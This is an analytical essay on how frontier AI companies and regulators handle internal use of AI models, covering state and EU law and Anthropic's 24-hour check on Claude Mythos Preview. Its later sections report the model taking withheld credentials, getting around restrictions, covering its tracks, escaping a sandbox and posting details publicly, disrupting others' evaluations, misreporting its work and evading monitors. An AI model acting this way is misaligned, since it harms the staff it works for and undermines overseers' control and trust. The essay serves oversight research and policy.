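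Much of Anthropic's first argument rested on Opus 4 being too weak to do much damage, which will stop being true as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, beyond which its policy at the time required a case on misalignment risks. But Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It had therefore already promised to write sabotage reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

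METR again agreed with the conclusion, describing the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible". It was less satisfied with the evidence. Opus 4.6 might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

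By August, Anthropic was treating irreversible harm from internal use as a separate concern. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that safeguards would probably keep such harm from becoming catastrophic, at least for the kinds of misalignment the company considered most plausible. For those kinds, the company judged catastrophe less likely from external use than from internal use.

Neither sabotage report served as clearance for internal use of the model it covered, because both models were already public. The pilot could serve as something like clearance for later models, because Anthropic argued, and METR agreed, that its conclusions also applied to future models within certain limits. If a new model was similar enough to Opus 4, Anthropic would already have an argument for using it.

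A much more capable model would need a new argument, and the least evidence for one is available before internal use. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator deciding whether staff may start using a new model has no such record. The company would have to base its case mainly on tests, which the model might recognise as tests, and on limits on what the model can read, change or run.

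## July 2025 to 2026: what the laws require for internal use

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote their own rules for internal use and can change them. Since July 2025, legal rules have applied as well. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that month, California enacted a law in September and New York followed in December. These rules require companies to plan for the risks and report on them, but not to get permission before their staff start using a new model. Several of the duties depend on undefined terms.

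### California requires a plan and regular summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties on internal use apply only to large developers, meaning those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

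The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition includes risks from a developer's own use of its model.

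SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it never releases. The developer of Heron, the invented research agent from earlier sections, could therefore use it internally for years without publishing a report.

It would still have to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent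 risk of death or serious injury.

If someone steals Heron's weights, the developer has to report the theft only once it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage. But if Heron deceives the developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it even if no harm has followed. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

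An earlier draft of the bill included a clause on publishing assessments of internal use, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which examined the bill that August. Late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

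California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The law gives no official the power to halt internal use.

### What counts as "extensive" use

One clause of SB 53 comes close to requiring a check before internal use. A developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". New York's law has the same clause, and neither law defines "extensively".

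*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the word could mean how long or how heavily staff use a model, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. These measures can conflict. If 2,000 employees use Heron to summarise meetings, its use is extensive by headcount but not very dangerous. If three engineers let Heron rewrite the training code overnight, it has almost no users, but this is the kind of use that worried Stix and colleagues.

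The developer will probably define "extensive" use itself, because it writes the framework. It could set the threshold at half its researchers having access, and hundreds of people might then work with Heron before any review. A definition based on permissions would cover the three engineers' use.

The word "extensive" appears only in the state laws' clause about reviewing safeguards, so the paper slightly overstates the problem when it describes extensive use as the threshold that triggers obligations under those laws. The regular summaries and the duty to manage catastrophic risk cover internal use of any extent. But the vague word does weaken the review before use, which is the part of the law closest to a clearance requirement.

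### New York signed a gate and then replaced it

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. In this version, "deploy" meant to use a model or make it available to others, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating it. But a company that used Heron to write code for Heron's successor would arguably be using the model rather than developing it, so the exceptions would not apply.

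Before deploying a model, a large developer had to have a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and for fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. On this reading, New York could have stopped a company from using a dangerous model internally.

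Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement that closely follows California's law. The new text, from the New York State Senate (2026), limits "deploy" to making a model available to third parties. It also drops the ban on unreasonable risk and the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. One change widened the law. The original had excluded most harm inflicted by other people unless, among other conditions, it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the replacement removes this language.

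New York's final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so as of December 2026 no developer yet owes the state a summary.

The new law is stricter than California's in several respects. Developers have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. They send their summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and can write rules that require further reporting. Repeated violations can cost developers up to $3 million each.

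New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people and doesn't have to mention any model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year of daily penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

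### Whether the EU's rules reach a model used only in-house

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and it places the strictest duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". A Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025 sets out how companies that sign it can comply.

The Code covers internal use in more detail than either state law. As Delaney and colleagues explain, signatories must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and protect against a model that sabotages the company or copies itself outside it. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

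All of this depends on whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, and still does in a May 2026 revision.

The uncertainty arises because the Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is roughly a model plus the tools and interface people need to use it. The Act covers a provider that places a system on the market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use". A company that gives its Paris staff an agent has therefore arguably put a system into service. But the systemic-risk duties apply to models, and the Act mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market.

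The Act may cover internal use through Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at its start. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal agents are systems because they have tools and permissions, so Pistillo thinks the Act covers most of the frontier models that companies use internally.

The same recital exempts a company from these duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that sorts expense claims might qualify, but it would be harder to argue that an agent writing the training code for the company's next model is inessential to its products.

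The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. A broad reading of this exemption could create a very large loophole, since AI companies describe much of their work as research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. On that reading, a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks would be exempt, but Heron would not if it helped build a commercial model. The European Commission could take a broader view and include very large AI research projects comparable to CERN's particle accelerator. A further exemption covers testing and development before a system enters service, so it would stop applying once Heron started its regular work.

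Location also matters, because many frontier developers are American. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises four readings under which the Act would cover internal use. Two require the company to make the system available in the EU, for instance to its own business there. Another requires only that staff in the EU use it. The broadest applies the Act if anyone in the EU uses the system's output, even if the agent and everyone who works with it are in California.

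Even if the Act applies, regulators might learn little. *Internal Deployment Gaps* observes that companies must give the AI Office a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. For purely internal models, the office would mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. But if Recital 97 treats an internal agent's model as on the market, the company should have to submit the detailed report too.

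The same question affects whether anyone could stop internal use. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it. It is unclear whether a company would then have to stop using a model it had never sold.

| Rules | In force | Regular reports on internal use | Serious incidents | Power to halt internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
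| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Confidential summaries, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Confidential summaries, normally every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | None based on a model's risk |
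| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | A description of safety processes and perhaps a detailed report, to the AI Office, if the Act applies | Within 2 to 15 days | Unclear |

### A federal bill with a gate in the usual place

On the day SB 53 became law, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has not become law. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps*, the bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers could not deploy a model without complying.

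This is a real clearance requirement with an outside examiner, who would see far more than a summary. But because the bill defines "deploy" as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", the ban would have no effect until a company tried to release Heron. A company that used Heron internally and ignored the programme might still be breaking the law. The evaluations are supposed to look for scheming and loss of control, which could already cause harm during internal use.

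California and New York require reports on internal use but receive only summaries. The federal programme in the bill could examine the model itself, but it could enforce its rules only at release. The federal bills of late 2026 take other approaches.

### Assessed in January, different by March

*Internal Deployment Gaps* uses an example like the following to show why assessments at fixed times suit internal systems badly. Suppose Heron's developer assesses it in January, then spends February fine-tuning it every day, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff work with it. By March, Heron may have abilities that nobody tested in January. A company has to keep a model it sells fairly stable for customers, but it can change an internal one whenever it likes. It can also split one assessed model into several variants that develop in different directions.

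Both state laws require a developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Suppose Heron's developer counts a change only if it improves Heron's research ability by at least 10%. If Heron improves by 1% a day, no single change counts, but after 28 days Heron is 32% better. These numbers are invented, but any rule applied to each change separately has the same fault.

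The regular summary is due at the end of March. The state laws require a summary of "any assessment" and don't specify how recent the assessment has to be, so the company could send California a summary of what it found in January.

The company could avoid much of this by comparing Heron with the version it last assessed instead of the previous day's. Heron would then cross the 10% mark on the tenth day. The EU's Code is closer to this approach, because it requires updates after particular events, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power to run on. But the company itself judges whether such changes have materially undermined its earlier case for safety.

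### Regulators can't ask about models they don't know exist

*Internal Deployment Gaps* describes a circular problem that regulators face because a purely internal model gives no outward sign that it exists. Before a regulator can demand information from a company, it has to know that the law covers that company. But this depends on facts the regulator can't yet demand, such as how much computing power the company used to train its model.

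Through disclosure statements, New York learns which large developers operate in the state, but not which models they use or what those models can do. California has no register of these developers.

California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and update them monthly on the investigation. These protections don't cover an ordinary engineer who sees Heron tampering with its logs, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections equivalent to SB 53's.

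Even when regulators know about a model, the summaries give them only the company's account of it. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, but officials would need other evidence to recognise a false statement. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with clinical trials, where drug companies submit detailed protocols before the trials begin.

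The paper suggests basing duties on what a system does, for example whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or performs work the company relies on. These duties would apply to Heron when the three engineers let it rewrite the training code. But regulators can't easily check what an internal system does, so the paper also considers a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model. Computing power is easier to measure, but it may be a poor guide to the danger. Regulators could also bar a company from releasing new models until it showed that its internal use complied with the rules, which would cost the company far more than a $1 million fine.

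### What evidence a report should contain

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't specify what the summaries must contain. A company could tell California little more than that it had assessed Heron and considered the risk acceptable. Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide to fill this gap. Its format is meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU while going beyond the legal minimum.

Their division into means, motive and opportunity can serve as a list of evidence to report. For means, the company could report Heron's scores on public tests and the share of programming tasks in the company's own code that Heron can complete. For motive, it would report how Heron behaves when it seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved, and any worrying incidents from its daily work, including minor ones. For opportunity, it would report how much of Heron's code it merges without human review,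 whether Heron can widen its own access, and how often the monitoring catches known bad behaviour. It could also deliberately train a misaligned model to test whether its safeguards detect it.

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from a lack of means to fail first, as models improve. They expect arguments from a lack of opportunity to last longer, but to become much harder to sustain once a model is better than people at finding security flaws. In the long run, companies will have to rely mainly on evidence about motive, which is the hardest to measure, so the reports will become harder to write as the models become more dangerous.

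The guide sets out three questions for deciding when a report is due. The company first asks whether the internal system is riskier than every model it has released. If so, it asks whether its last argument for safety still holds. If the model's means, motive or opportunity have increased since then, the company has 14 days to send the regulator an update. Otherwise, it reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up.

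In the February example, these rules would require an update once Heron's growing abilities undermined the January assessment. But the guide treats adding a single new tool as a minor change, which is reasonable for a calculator but much less so for internet access. The 14-day period also means Heron could use its new abilities for two weeks before any regulator heard about them.

Under the guide, a company should argue that the risk from internal use isn't meaningfully greater than the risk from AI the public can already use. It doesn't have to show that there is no risk. This comparison focuses attention on what is different about internal use, such as wider access and weaker safeguards. However, the standard also becomes easier to meet whenever any developer releases a more dangerous model.

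Details about the company's defences against its own staff would go in a confidential annex, since a disloyal employee could use them to get around those defences. Delaney and colleagues stress that reporting alone is not enough, and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess the reports.

### Fifteen questions, four of them urgent

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", even if the public can use the same model. These tasks include AI research, producing training data and maintaining core infrastructure.

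The paper lists fifteen questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and picks out four that would be especially informative for relatively little burden:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
3. What safeguards are in place?
4. What proportion of changes to the training of frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

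The fourth question may be the most valuable, because its answer is a number that regulators can track over time. If the share of changes that people review falls from 95% to 60% in three months, people have given up a good deal of control over how the company builds its next model. Even at 95%, the unreviewed changes might include the most important ones.

Publishing all the answers could help rivals and attackers, and a misaligned model could learn how the monitoring works. If one company revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, others might hurry to do the same. The paper recommends short public summaries, with the sensitive details going only to regulators and trusted evaluators. It also warns that a company may avoid examining its own practices closely so that it has no bad news to disclose. Limiting what is made public helps less with this problem,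 because a company can be as reluctant to give bad news to a regulator as to the public.

The paper recommends that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Unlike Delaney and colleagues' proposal, it would require companies to report every new privileged use, even if their existing safety argument already covers it. If Heron started producing training data for its successor, the company would have to tell regulators even if it didn't think the risk had grown.

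The paper acknowledges that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but it expects companies to have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since a company might gain far more than $1 million from a few more weeks of fast research, and regulators may never find the evidence that would expose a misleading summary.

### When a company's own gate becomes law

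The state laws require developers to plan and report. They require clearance for internal use only if a large developer has committed to it in its published framework, which the developer must then follow. If Heron's developer wrote in its framework that a safety panel must approve every agent before internal use, and then skipped the panel, California could fine it.

This gives some force to promises that were previously voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can't be fined for ignoring an internal gate that its framework doesn't include, and it can remove an existing gate if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine for a single violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

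Under SB 53, a company could therefore finish training Heron on a Monday in January, give it access to the training code the next day and not tell the state about it until March, as long as the company's own framework allowed this.

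## February to April 2026: Anthropic's 24-hour check before internal use

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team looked for signs that the model might act against the company, then made it available to staff on 24 February 2026. Neither California's law nor Anthropic's own policy required a particular test before staff could start using the model. The public learned about the check 42 days later, on 7 April, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In it, the company also admitted that the check had missed the most worrying behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), calls the check an important detail that others had overlooked.

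### How the check worked

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as it judged it ready, based on capability and safety tests run during training. A new snapshot could go straight from those tests into coding tools that carry out many steps with little human approval.

Anthropic changed this because Mythos Preview had improved so much during training. It worried that a misaligned model with these abilities could do damage from inside the company's own systems. For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the first version that was ready for work. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. They included:

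- **An automated audit.** Another AI model put Mythos Preview into many invented situations and looked for bad behaviour. The testers also audited a version in which they had suppressed the model's awareness that it might be in a test.
- **A replay of real work.** The testers gave the model a week's worth of requests that staff had sent to coding agents, and monitored what it did with them.
- **Tests of concealment.** These measured how well the model could evade safeguards, how much reasoning it could do without writing it down, and whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.
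- **Attempts to corrupt it.** Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team also reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. It combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before allowing staff to use the model as an agent.

Stix and colleagues had proposed a similar procedure ten months earlier, in which one group tests the model and another decides whether it can be used. But they wanted to keep that decision away from researchers who were eager to use the model, and Anthropic's research leaders presumably were eager. Anthropic's account of the check also doesn't mention any result that it had agreed in advance would rule out using the model. If none was set, the leaders had to decide how much a bad result mattered after they had seen it.

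Anthropic lost only one day of the agent's work to the check, so by the earlier break-even calculation, even a modest chance of catching a serious fault would justify it.

### What the testers found

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with Anthropic's, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case, it told the user about its malicious instructions instead of following them.

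Other results were less reassuring. Mythos Preview was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do substantially more reasoning without writing it down, making it more plausible that it could plan something without leaving readable evidence. METR had raised a similar concern about Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

The model also misrepresented its own work. It made up steps or inputs, and on difficult mathematics it sometimes submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic found this harder to spot in such a competent model, but could still detect it.

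A clean test result is weaker evidence when the model is good at hiding things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers initially think there is a 1% chance that a model is a schemer. If their tests would expose four schemers out of five, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.2%. If a stealthier schemer would pass half the time, a pass lowers it only to about 0.5%. The findings on concealment should therefore have made Anthropic somewhat less confident in the main finding, although they were not evidence that the model was hiding anything.

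### What happened once staff used the model

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, staff used Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and the development of safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. It did not have permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the things Anthropic feared from a misaligned model, such as tampering with safety research or with later models' training data. The company accepted that it couldn't rule out any of these dangers on the basis of limited permissions alone.

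Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. If it counted them up to the publication of the card, that is roughly one every day or two. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic changed its training several times in response. The incidents it describes were of several kinds:

- **Taking access that it didn't have.** The model obtained resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including login credentials for internal services. Occasionally it did this after a warning not to work around the obstacle.
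- **Covering its tracks.** In one case, the model came across the exact answer to a question by a prohibited route. It then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate.
- **Publishing internal material.** While preparing some code for a member of staff, the model posted it on a public website, which the person had not wanted.
- **Disrupting other people's work.** A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped all similar evaluations that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

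Another incident occurred during a test of an early version that was already in internal use. A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its escape on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic says the model did not show that it could reach its own weights or any of the company's internal systems.

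Automated monitoring gave a rough estimate of how common such behaviour was. Most of the rates are per completion (a single response from the model), and a long task can involve many completions.

| Behaviour | How often the monitoring found it |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction in order to finish a task | Less than 0.01% of completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% of completions |
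| Clear dishonesty | Less than 0.0002% of completions |
| Moving data without authorisation | Less than 0.0002% of completions |
| Covering up a violation | Less than one in a million coding transcripts |
| Trying to manipulate an AI model that was judging its work | Fewer than ten cases |

Anthropic found no clear case of a cover-up in the final version, but found that it still tried to get around restrictions and, very occasionally, put confidential information on pages outsiders could open.

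After a long investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish the tasks people gave it, in ways they didn't want, and was not pursuing a hidden goal. This is better news than scheming would have been, but a model can deceive the people it works for without a long-term plan. When Anthropic examined the early versions' internal activity during the cover-ups, it found activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous.

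The company also admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first used them, and wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent". It ultimately considered the risk manageable. Some of the damage was easy to repair, since researchers can restart an evaluation, but published material is harder to take back because someone may already have copied it.

### Why a better-behaved model caused more trouble

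By Anthropic's measures, every version of Mythos Preview was less inclined to misbehave than Claude Opus 4.6. The company still thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest misalignment risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on much more dangerous climbs.

If a new model acts recklessly half as often per task, but staff trust it with five times as many tasks, it will take two and a half times as many reckless actions. Each one may also do more harm, because a better model finds ways past obstacles that would have stopped an older one. People also watch the model less closely because it usually does well.

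This is a difficulty for any check that compares a new model with its predecessor. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on tests of how it was inclined to behave, so the comparison made it look safer. The testers would also have had to predict how staff would use it once they discovered how capable it was. The replay of real requests may not have shown such uses, because staff had written those requests for weaker agents.

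Anthropic urged its outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse, while its own staff were using it in security work and in training other models. Anthropic can watch its own agents more closely than its customers' agents, which partly explains why its advice was more cautious than its own practice. But Stix and colleagues thought mistakes in training and security would be the hardest to undo.

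### How many samples a rare fault takes

A short test can easily miss a behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. If a behaviour occurs with probability *r* in each completion, and the completions are independent, the chance that *n* completions contain no example is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this has to fall to 5%:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

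Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *r*). The top is very close to −3, and for small *r* the bottom is very close to −*r*, so

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

The testers need about 30,000 completions at a rate of 0.01% and 1.5 million at 0.0002%. For a cover-up that occurs in one of every million transcripts, they need 3 million transcripts. Anthropic published only upper limits on its rates, so the true requirements could be larger.

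How long this takes depends on how many people use the model. The table uses illustrative figures of 10,000 completions a day for a small testing group and a million a day for the whole company.

| Rate of the behaviour | Completions needed | Time for the testing group | Time for the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
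| 0.0002% | 1.5 million | 150 days | 36 hours |

On these numbers, a 24-hour check by the small group has about a 63% chance of revealing the most common behaviour in the table, but only about 10% for the next and 2% for the rarest. Ordinary use would probably reveal even the rarest within two days. But if the company relies on ordinary use to find the fault, it should expect about three real incidents by the time it reaches 95% confidence, because a sample of 3 ÷ *r* completions contains three examples on average.

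Testers can produce extra completions automatically, as Anthropic did with its audit. The standard version of that audit has 2,300 sessions. If each session counts as one sample, the audit has about a 21% chance of revealing a behaviour with a rate of 0.01%, and about a 0.5% chance at 0.0002%. The real chances were probably higher, because Anthropic used a larger version for the 24-hour check and each session contains more than one completion.

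The formula also assumes that someone recognises the behaviour when it happens. If the monitor catches only half the examples, the testers need twice as many completions. The bigger problem turned out to be the formula's assumption that the behaviour is as common in tests as in real work.

### Was the check too short?

Anthropic reviewed the exercise and explained why it had missed so much. The team hadn't tested the model in enough of the long working sessions that worried it most, because the AI model that ran the audit had difficulty simulating very long sessions convincingly. The worst behaviours were so rare that finding them would have required a large number of transcripts. Because only a few people had access to the model, it was also used in a narrower range of situations. With only 24 hours available, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures. Anthropic thought it should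 also have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier snapshot, to fix technical problems before the 24 hours began.

Two of these explanations suggest that the check was too short. In a week, the team could have collected more transcripts and spent time on less obvious failures. In the example above, three days would have been enough to find a behaviour with a rate of 0.01%.

More time would not have helped if the tests never produced the conditions in which the model misbehaves. If an agent becomes reckless only after hours of frustrating work on a real network, its rate of reckless behaviour in short simulated sessions may be zero, in which case no number of those sessions would reveal the problem. Anthropic leans towards this second explanation, and says it is still difficult to test how a model behaves in such settings outside real use.

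Taken strictly, the second explanation would count against any check before internal use, because the company could find out about incidents only by letting the agent cause them. I don't think the evidence supports that strict reading. Some of the behaviour had already appeared in training, where the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It gained more access than it was supposed to have in about 0.2%. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, and even 200,000 would contain about 100 attempts to get around the network restrictions. Some of these episodes may date from after 24 February. But Anthropic says it had seen loosely similar behaviour in training before internal use began, and wasn't sure whether it would carry over to real work. So at least part of the problem was that Anthropic had evidence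 but wasn't sure how to interpret it.

In these incidents, the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. Testers can recreate those situations. If they make up 1% of all work and account for every attempt, a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of all completions occurs in 1% of the completions where the model is stuck. Testers would then need 300 of those, instead of 30,000 ordinary ones, to be likely to see it. A small team could run that many in a day by giving the model tasks that it doesn't have the permissions to finish.

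However, Anthropic learned much of this pattern from internal use. Once it knew what to look for, it added some tests for it, but the next model may fail in a way nobody has thought to test. Better tests can therefore reduce how much a company has to learn from accidents, probably by more than a longer version of the same check would, but they can't replace careful use.

Anthropic could have added a stage between the small testing group and widespread use. For the first week or two, many staff could have used the model on varied work while it had no access to the open internet or to other people's jobs. This would have eased the conflict between limiting access and seeing the model in enough different situations. It would also have prevented some of the incidents if the restrictions had held, but they might not have, because the model got around restrictions in several of the incidents.

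Learning from internal use also depends on the monitoring. AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* that pilot use inside the company is valuable evidence if someone monitors it properly. He is less sure that Anthropic would notice a problem, because it missed break-ins by its models during later security tests until it reviewed its records.

### Whether the February risk report should have covered the model

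On 24 February, Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to staff, brought in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and published its first risk report under the new rules. The most capable model in that report was Opus 4.6. After the system card revealed the date internal use began, some readers asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview too.

The policy required a risk report to cover an internal model when Anthropic determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic had been worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold back a model from internal use for the first time. It probably would not have done this unless it thought the model *could* pose greater risks, which was enough to meet the policy's condition.

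On the other hand, the policy left the decision to Anthropic, and the check had just ended with a recommendation to go ahead. Anthropic says it learned how risky the early versions were only after staff had started using them. Even in April, it rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Whether that increase is a significant additional risk is a matter of judgement.

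The shared date doesn't show that Anthropic arranged the timing to keep the model out of the report, though it made some readers suspicious. If Anthropic had wanted that, it could have started internal use a day later and avoided the question. It isn't clear whether the report or the model's availability came first on 24 February. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

If Anthropic decided between reports that the model qualified, it had 30 days from that decision to publish a discussion of it. It published one on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, so it would have met the deadline only if it decided on 8 March or later. It may never have made such a decision. In the system card, it says instead that it published because the policy requires a discussion whenever it *releases* a significantly more capable model.

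So Anthropic may well have kept to its rules. But its risk report left out the most capable model its staff were using when the report was published. For the next six weeks, readers could not have learned this from Anthropic's reports.

According to thezvi, the company's second risk report, from August, discusses two internal models and describes the situation as of 15 July, about a month before publication. A fixed cut-off date would have settled the February dispute, because a model that staff first used on the day of publication would fall outside the report, but readers would not have learned about the model any sooner.

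### Whether Anthropic has repeated the check

In April, Anthropic promised to repeat the check for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests beforehand and run more of them inside the tools its staff use.

Anthropic's later system cards don't show whether it repeated the 24-hour check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, describes substantial internal use before release and reports what the monitoring found. The April card had a separate section on the check, but the June card doesn't, and neither does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September. Anthropic could have repeated the check without giving it a section, so the omission is weak evidence that it stopped. But outsiders can't tell from the later cards whether the check became longer or better, or what any later check found.

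The monitoring results suggest that the underlying problem remained. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had, in less than 0.01% of completions. Mythos 5.1 occasionally did so too, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The monitoring found no sign of long-term strategic deception in either model. A rate below 0.01% still means up to 100 cases per million completions, so a good check before internal use should by now look for this behaviour specifically.

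OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies also require a check before some internal uses, but they don't describe what happened when a particular model was checked. Anthropic's account was useful because it described this, including the failures.

Anthropic might not have published even this account if it had kept the model entirely to itself. System cards normally accompany a release, and Anthropic wrote this one when it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If one of these models fails a check before internal use, or passes and then causes trouble, the public may hear about it only if Anthropic includes it in a risk report.

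## February to November 2026: incidents and outside inspection

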